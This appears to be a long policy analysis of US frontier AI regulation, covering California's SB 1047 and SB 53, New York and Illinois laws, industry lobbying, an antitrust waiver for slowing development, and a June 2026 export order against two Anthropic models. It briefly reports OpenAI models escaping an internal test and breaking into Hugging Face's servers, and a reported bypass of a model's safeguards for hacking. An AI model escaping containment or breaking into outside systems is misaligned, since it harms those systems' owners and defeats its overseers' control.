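Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to switch off any model they controlled.

*California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticized the bill's first draft. The draft required developers to predict a model's abilities before training it and to certify the prediction, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Perjury normally requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake should not have been a crime. But a formal certificate would have suggested that developers could reliably predict a model's abilities, which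 even they could not do.

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In August, Wiener amended it in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante in the legal newsletter *IRIS*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes. The final bill still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

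AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it, but after the amendments Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, among the bill's supporters. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, siding with most of Silicon Valley. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said in a published statement that the bill would have stifled innovation.

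In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objections were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it applied the same strict standards whether people used a model for trivial tasks or critical decisions. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

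A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models regardless of what people use them for. His objections to SB 1047 therefore don't fully explain why he treated the two bills differently. The bigger difference was that SB 53 required much less of developers, as most of the industry had wanted. Newsom may still have been consistent, since a law that covers the wrong models does less damage if it requires less.

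### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on a replacement. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The next month, Wiener added new transparency rules for frontier developers to SB 53, an existing bill that had passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0. In an analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047.

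SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, defined as incidents that seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a detailed safety framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks. Brookings describes the other main duties. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on its abilities and intended uses. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

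The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in less than an hour, so the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The version that became law is much closer to SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. However, it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

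Illinois went further than either state. Its law, SB 315, is the first to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster. SB 1047 would also have required audits, so Illinois revived one of the duties California had dropped.

| Bill | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
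|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Precautions against catastrophe, ability to switch models off, audits, a state board | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
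| Illinois SB 315 | Similar transparency rules, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The companies have since turned to Congress. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law that would build on the state laws, an approach Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism". The same week, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for three years and quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about dangerous AI. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September. If it passes one, developers could meet some of their duties under all three state laws by following equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier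 AI Laws* (2026) explains.

A company might want a federal law because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, or because it expects Congress to write a weaker law than Illinois did. Its support for federal regulation is therefore hard to interpret unless it also says how strict the law should be.

### Do companies want weak rules?

The most detailed evidence on how companies influence American AI policy comes from 17 expert interviews by Wei and colleagues. Experts named agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, industry influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

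A company can help set the agenda just by publishing a voluntary safety policy. Some of the experts worried that policies such as the one Anthropic adopted in 2023 would become the starting point for legislation, and this seems to have happened. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are much like documents leading developers were already publishing. Wei and colleagues point out that this need not be harmful, because a voluntary policy may be a good model for a law. But the companies still had a large part in deciding what legislators thought was normal.

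The study has limits. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they interviewed nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts gave 14 answers about what AI regulation should achieve, so they might not agree on which laws served the public. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, when SB 1047 was at most a few weeks old.

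For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings and hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

These numbers are weak evidence of how much capture there is. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories, chosen more systematically. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories, so the total depends heavily on how many articles came from each source.

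Some of the mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that breaks copyright law has disregarded a rule, but it hasn't influenced the rule in its own favour. Birhane and colleagues count such violations, which were among the most common items. The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion.

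Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. The Reuters stories they studied came from three periods around international AI summits, none of which included August or September 2024, when Wiener amended SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. The study provides a useful list of things to look for, but neither it nor the interviews can explain why the state laws took the form they did.

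### Lobbying and campaign money

Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 represented industry, and that the total number had risen by 120 per cent since 2022. Some of that growth would have happened whatever the companies wanted, because Congress had begun to discuss AI much more.

Companies and their executives also fund election campaigns. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped set up a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Birhane and colleagues report that the super PAC had pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

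Pledges and announcements show what donors wanted, but not whether their spending achieved it. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare the votes on AI bills of legislators who were similar except for the money spent for or against them. Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws in 2026, after the super PAC began operating, so the threat of campaign spending did not stop every legislature from acting.

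### Staff who change sides

An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid annoying it. A company that hires former officials also gets their contacts and their knowledge of how a law came about. Wei and colleagues mention a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who went to work on policy at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The experts disagreed about whether such moves were already a serious problem, but several expected more of them once there were AI laws to interpret.

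California's SB 53 provides some recent examples. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 writers, advises the state on how to apply the law. Its notes on contributors give unusually full details of where they went next. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, also helped write the report on which SB 53 is based and is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

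None of this shows that the advice was biased. Few people understand frontier AI well, and both governments and companies want to hire them. *Trust but Verify* also recommends more oversight in some respects, including better ways to test companies' claims. But SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on the government to check them. The checking will be weaker if the people best able to do it expect to work for the companies later. A waiting period between jobs would reduce this risk but also make it harder for governments to recruit experts.

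### Do the largest companies want to shut out rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers. He noted that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

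Only three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two doubted this was happening. One argued that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet found a way to make money from their products. That argument was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date. The other thought regulation was irrelevant as a barrier when training a model could cost a billion dollars, which is still partly convincing.

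Companies that allege capture can be self-interested too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of them, such as Andreessen Horowitz. An investor with stakes in many AI start-ups would benefit from lighter rules whether or not Anthropic's motives were good.

### The antitrust waiver

The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted leading developers to coordinate on how fast they built more powerful AI, and asked the US government for an antitrust waiver to allow this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call to slow down (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief then said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

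American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. A company may decide by itself to slow down, but an agreement between rivals to do so looks much like an agreement to make less of a product. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on developing better models. If both halve their spending, neither falls behind and each saves $5 billion. If only one does, it saves $5 billion but might lose $8 billion of sales to the other. Neither would slow down alone, but both would gain from an agreement, and their customers would wait longer for better models.

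A company would want this pact whether it feared a catastrophe or only wanted to save money, so we can infer very little about motives from the request for a waiver.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already made an illegal agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei's statement could help either side. It shows that he thought an agreement without a waiver might be illegal, but he was also asking the government for permission in public, which a member of a secret cartel would be unlikely to do. Altman argued that safety work could go ahead without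 a waiver, and such work is lawful if the companies don't also agree to limit competition.

Critics outside the courts focused on the waiver itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a "ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

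If the leading companies agreed to slow down, smaller rivals outside the pact could keep working at full speed and catch up. The pact would protect the leaders only if it came with rules that slowed everyone else down. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI called for international technical standards nine days after Amodei's essay, and that critics saw both proposals as partly intended to entrench the largest companies. Standards could have that effect if they were expensive to meet. A sincere slowdown would also need them, since there is little point in pausing if a less careful rival takes the lead.

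The breadth of the exemption matters more than the companies' reasons for wanting it. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, which would do little to reduce competition. An exemption for agreements on the pace of development would reduce it much more. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies that want to share warnings about a dangerous flaw, but probably not for those that want to agree on when to train their next models.

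### Testing the two claims

The claim that companies weakened the laws meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The test requires a shift away from the public interest, which the industry must have intended and helped to cause. The laws moved in the industry's direction: California dropped SB 1047's audits and its state board, and New York dropped its ban on releasing certain dangerous models. Many companies openly wanted weaker duties, and there is direct evidence that the industry's advice led to the amendments of August 2024. The evidence that the industry caused the veto is circumstantial. Newsom sided with most of the industry, and gave reasons that would also have counted against the law he signed a year later.

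It is harder to show that these changes harmed the public. Removing the perjury penalty probably improved SB 1047. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers add that transparency laws produce the evidence legislators need to write better laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, however, that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, so a company can publish a poor framework and follow it faithfully.

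If the lobbying harmed the public, it was most likely what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. SB 53 gives the state information about accidents that it would not otherwise receive, at a small cost to very large companies. The law probably protects the public less than SB 1047 would have, but it protects the public more than no law would.

Some companies may well want protection from competitors, but so far no state law gives them much of it, so the claim that large companies are shutting out rivals fails. None of the three state laws puts its heaviest duties on small companies, and none requires a licence to build or sell a model. Congress had not granted the antitrust exemption either. A requirement to get official permission before releasing a model would be a more serious barrier, and the federal government came close to imposing one in June 2026.

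### Does a revenue threshold protect small firms?

A revenue threshold solves much of the problem that small developers had with the GDPR. Suppose writing and updating a safety framework costs $5 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, while a company just below it pays nothing. The cost is also small compared with the billion dollars that a company may spend on training a model, so a newcomer that can afford the training can also afford to comply.

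Under SB 53, even a small company that trains a large enough model must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical incidents. These duties cost less than a full framework, and an accident matters to the public regardless of the developer's revenue.

The threshold's weakness is that revenue measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and train a very powerful model before it had any sales. It would not have to publish a framework at the stage when its staff were least experienced. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047, whose threshold depended on the cost of training.

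There is still a good argument for using size to decide which companies to regulate. Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating large AI businesses as a whole, as governments do with banks and insurers, partly because thresholds based on computing power soon go out of date. A legislature could combine the two approaches by counting a company's research spending as well as its revenue. That would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales but still exempt a small firm that only adapts other companies' models.

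### How to recognise sincere support

The most useful evidence would be a company's support for a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is only weak evidence of this kind. The law's revenue threshold counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but the company had published a safety policy two years before the law required one, so it had little to lose. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues, a former congressional staffer, thought that large companies might support laws that copy their existing practices because competitors would then have to bear the same costs.

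Another useful test is whether a company keeps supporting a rule after the rule becomes inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. A company that sincerely wanted to be bound would favour a law that prevented this. SB 53 only partly prevents it, because each developer writes its own framework and can change it.

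Finally, researchers could compare what companies say in public with what they ask for in private. Wei and colleagues found that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private. Publishing the amendments each company requested would show whether a company that praised a bill had also tried to remove its main requirements. Disclosing that a lobbyist met a legislator would not show this, and one of the experts expected such disclosures to help only slightly.

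## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, the federal government required Anthropic to have a licence before foreigners could use two models it had already released. No state law requires a licence to release a frontier model. The government acted under export law and had published no standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous. The order cut off customers all over the world, including organisations that used one of the models to protect their own software. This disruption is much easier to establish than any gain in safety.

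### Ten days from voluntary review to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. A developer that took part would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and would help the government choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise the government to require a licence or other permission to release a model.

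Anthropic launched two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations securing their own software, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over government records. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

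On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after obtaining commitments from Anthropic on testing and cooperation.

### A licence to use a chatbot

The government usually controls an export by adding the item to a published list, often after asking the public for comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can instead use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

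*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why this use of export controls was new. When someone types a question into Fable and gets an answer, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

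The department cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is meant to keep American products away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the department used it to restrict every foreigner, including people in allied countries.

The government's best argument relies on a rule about "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers whether letting someone use a model could count as releasing it. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, so access may eventually reveal some of the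 technology. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can similarly, with a lot of effort, work backwards from the program to something like its original code.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another argument, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. This would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would support blocking all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the main point in dispute.

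Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain". On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. Officials had similar freedom under the encryption controls of the 1990s, but those controls at least set a limit on key length that companies could design for.

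### Two accounts of the danger

Both public accounts of the danger come from interested parties. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, he said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that allowed the model to be used as a cyberweapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. Amazon had money to lose from a shutdown, which makes its warning somewhat more credible.

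Anthropic responded on the day of the order in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also said that the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that defeated all of them.

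If Anthropic was right about other models, the order could not have prevented much harm. Suppose attackers could find 100 serious software flaws a month using Fable with its safeguards bypassed. Removing Fable would prevent at most five of those discoveries if attackers could find 95 of the flaws with other public models, but up to 80 if they could find only 20. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said officials had described their evidence only verbally, so outsiders could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

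Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so a standard of recalling models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if it applied to every developer. This is a good argument against a rule that any bypass justifies a recall, but it does not answer the government's claim that this bypass was serious. To settle that, the two sides needed an agreed measure of how much extra help to attackers is too much. The executive order had called for such a measure, but the agencies had until 1 August to produce it.

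The two sides disagreed less about whether the government should be able to stop a release than about the procedure for doing so. Amodei had argued in an essay that same month that the government should have this power over models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Losing its best product gave the company an obvious reason to ask for more procedure, but it had asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions before the letter arrived.

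### What the shutdown cost

The order was meant to keep a hacking tool away from America's enemies, but Glasswing members, who were using Mythos 5 to defend against them, also lost access for at least two weeks. The government began restoring access with American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that officials recognised the problem. Rozenshtein pointed out that the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees could also have kept out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the weakness. Nobody has reported how many flaws went unrepaired as a result, or whether the shutdown prevented any attacks.

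Foreign competitors saw an opportunity. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone in any country could download it and run it on their own computers. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from Alibaba, another Chinese company. The Japanese developer Sakana promised customers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

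Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. The advertising was probably a response, but training a model takes longer than a day, so these developers must already have been preparing their releases. Chinese models that anyone can download were also gaining customers long before June. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, their share rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The order had lasted less than three weeks when Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote, so it can explain very little of that rise.

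A loss of trust may matter more in the long run. The administration had a programme to help American companies sell AI systems abroad, and applications closed on the day it lifted the controls. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said in the Axios article *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the order showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. Industry representatives said foreign customers would hesitate to depend on a product that the US government could switch off. A White House spokesman replied that the government was balancing innovation against national security. A lobbyist thought the order might be a one-off.

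If foreign customers switch to downloadable models, some of the danger will move with them. This displaced risk would be harder to control, because Anthropic can watch for misuse of Fable, repair its safeguards or withdraw it, but no developer can recall a model from other people's computers. No one has yet measured how many customers switched because of the order.

The order's main benefit may have been the commitments on testing and cooperation, but these are hard to credit fully to the order because Anthropic had already let the government test Fable before launch.

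### Was the order political?

The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was challenging in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

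Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its newest model, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. This is evidence against the idea that officials only wanted to hurt Anthropic, as is Amazon's reported part in raising the alarm. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same.

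The evidence does not settle the question, largely because there was no standard. If the government had published a threshold in advance, anyone with access to the test results could have checked whether Fable crossed it and GPT-5.5 did not. Without one, nobody can prove whether an official acted fairly or vindictively.

### The framework the government would not publish

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day officials explained it to a group of invited companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026).

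Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some details from people briefed on those meetings. The framework applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer has to keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

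The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. This helps small developers and researchers, who often rely on them. But a review before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The gap is tolerable as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, because reviewers will then have some warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

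### Voluntary review or de facto licensing?

De facto licensing means that firms need official permission to release a product even though no statute requires it. Conner (2026) applied the term to the administration's new system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare. He had already made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but thinks the steps together amount to one because the export order showed companies what might happen if they refused to cooperate.

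His best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited for this permission even though no law required it to. Fear of an order like Anthropic's may not have been its only motive, since it described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

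Even an uncertain threat can have this effect. Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day. Waiting 30 days for a review costs the developer $300 million. If refusing carries a one-in-five chance of a year-long ban, the expected cost of refusing is $730 million, so the developer will volunteer for the review. An 18-day ban like Anthropic's would cost $180 million, less than waiting. But a company deciding whether to cooperate cannot know how long a ban would last, and Anthropic did not know on 12 June.

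The case against Conner's label is that it rests on one order that the government soon reversed and one delay that OpenAI agreed to. Trump had also expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. The government might therefore prefer an informal system, because it is much harder for a company to challenge a request it has agreed to than a licensing rule. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is less clear that it describes every release since, because outsiders cannot see which models the government reviewed or what it asked the developers to change.

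Official review before release can be open and formal. China requires a security assessment and a filing with its internet regulator before a company can offer an AI service to the public, and more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. China also uses the process to control the models' output, so it is a poor example to copy, but developers there know that they need approval. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, as long as the government discloses its decision and the courts can review it.

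### Who knows the rules

There are good reasons to keep part of the system secret. If the government published its exact tests of hacking ability, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile governments would learn which weaknesses most worried American officials. These reasons don't apply to the basic procedure, such as who takes part, how long a review lasts and how a company can dispute the result. On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for documents on this procedure, leaving out the classified tests. It sued on 1 September, when the agencies had not produced the documents.

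Keeping the review framework secret favours companies that officials have already shown it to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the text published. A company that knows the rules can plan a launch around a 30-day review, while a newcomer may not learn that it needs one until its product is ready and it is already paying staff. This barrier to entry is small for now, because the framework seems unlikely to cover most companies with less advanced models, but it could become serious for any company that catches up with the leaders.

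It also makes the tests harder to improve. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent investigators published detailed reports on 26 August. Other developers could learn from the reports, but Protect Democracy points out that outside researchers could not tell whether the government's review tested for the same kind of failure.

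The lawsuit had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September, but they revealed very little of the framework, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October the White House and several leading companies published a separate set of voluntary promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left important questions open.

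By early December, the government did not appear to have published the framework itself. It had therefore still not officially answered Conner's questions about which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether developers may share their models with foreign governments.

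## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only the study of medical devices offers good evidence that a rule increased the harm it aimed to reduce. In the other cases, the harm fell on different people, nobody has measured it, or the rule looks bad only when compared with a stricter one. The table separates drugs from devices, and the GDPR from the AI Act, because the evidence for each differs.

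| Case | Harm aimed at | What went wrong | Evidence that people were worse off than without the rule | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval after 1962 | Dangerous and useless drugs | Useful drugs came late or never | Good for fewer drugs, weak for net harm | Partial: faster reviews after about 17 years, and again after 30 |
| Medical device review | Injuries from faulty devices | FDA clearance shielded makers from lawsuits | Fairly good for older, moderate-risk devices | Partial: the FDA has relaxed the rules for some types |
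| Nuclear safety rules | Accidents and radiation | Reactors cost more, so coal and gas replaced some of them | Strong that losing nuclear power costs lives, weak on how much safety rules contributed | Partial: limits on design changes in 1985; ALARA under revision after about 50 years |
| Encryption export controls | Foreign messages the NSA could not read | Companies put weak encryption in American products | Strong for users' data, unknown for national security | Most controls ended 8 years after the 40-bit limit began; the weak software lasted 15 more |
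| Boeing 737 MAX certification | Air crashes | The FAA relied on Boeing to explain its own design | Very weak: closer oversight might have prevented the crashes, but no oversight would probably have been worse | Grounded 4½ months after the first crash; new law after about 2 years |
| GDPR | Misuse of personal data | High fixed costs for small developers | Good for fewer apps, none for net harm | Little, though some effects faded within months |
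| EU AI Act (high-risk duties) | Harm from AI in uses such as hiring | Technical standards ran late | None yet, because the duties have not begun | Postponed by 12 to 16 months, six days before the main deadline |
| New York City hiring law | Biased hiring software | Employers decided whether the law covered them | Weak: probably little change either way | City promised better enforcement after about 2½ years |
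| State frontier AI laws | Catastrophes caused by AI | Companies sought weaker duties and often got them | None: probably better than no law | Illinois brought back audits about 2 years after California's veto, starting in 2028 |
| June 2026 order | Foreign use of AI models for hacking | No published standard, and defenders lost access | Strong for disruption, unknown for attacks | Lifted after 18 days; review framework still secret |

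### Harmful, expensive or ineffective

When the FDA stopped reviewing devices such as ventilator tubing, injuries fell, apparently because manufacturers became easier to sue. The review had therefore protected patients less well than the courts did, but that doesn't mean it was worse than having neither. The FAA's rule on pilot training may also have worked against its own aim, since it gave Boeing a reason to reject a backup airspeed indicator. But nobody knows whether the indicator would have prevented either crash, and the rule was part of a system under which flying became much safer.

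Drug approval, nuclear safety rules and encryption controls probably did much of what their designers wanted while seriously harming other people. Whether the benefits justified the harm depends on how one values things that are hard to compare, such as a secret the NSA learned in 1995 and a password stolen in 2015. The GDPR fits this pattern less clearly, because its costs were high but its measured gains in privacy were small.

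New York City's hiring law did almost nothing. It is too early to say whether the same is true of California's SB 53, which has been in force for eleven months. The June 2026 order cannot be placed in any of these groups because the evidence that would settle whether it prevented attacks is secret.

How quickly officials correct a harmful rule seems to depend less on the size of the harm than on whether the victims can see it and complain. Anthropic knew at once how the June order had harmed it. The company announced on 30 June that it would start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). People who might have lived if a drug had arrived sooner, or if a coal plant had closed, did not know that a rule had affected them, and those rules lasted for decades. The June order was also unusually easy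 to reverse, because officials had imposed it by letter and could lift it the same way.

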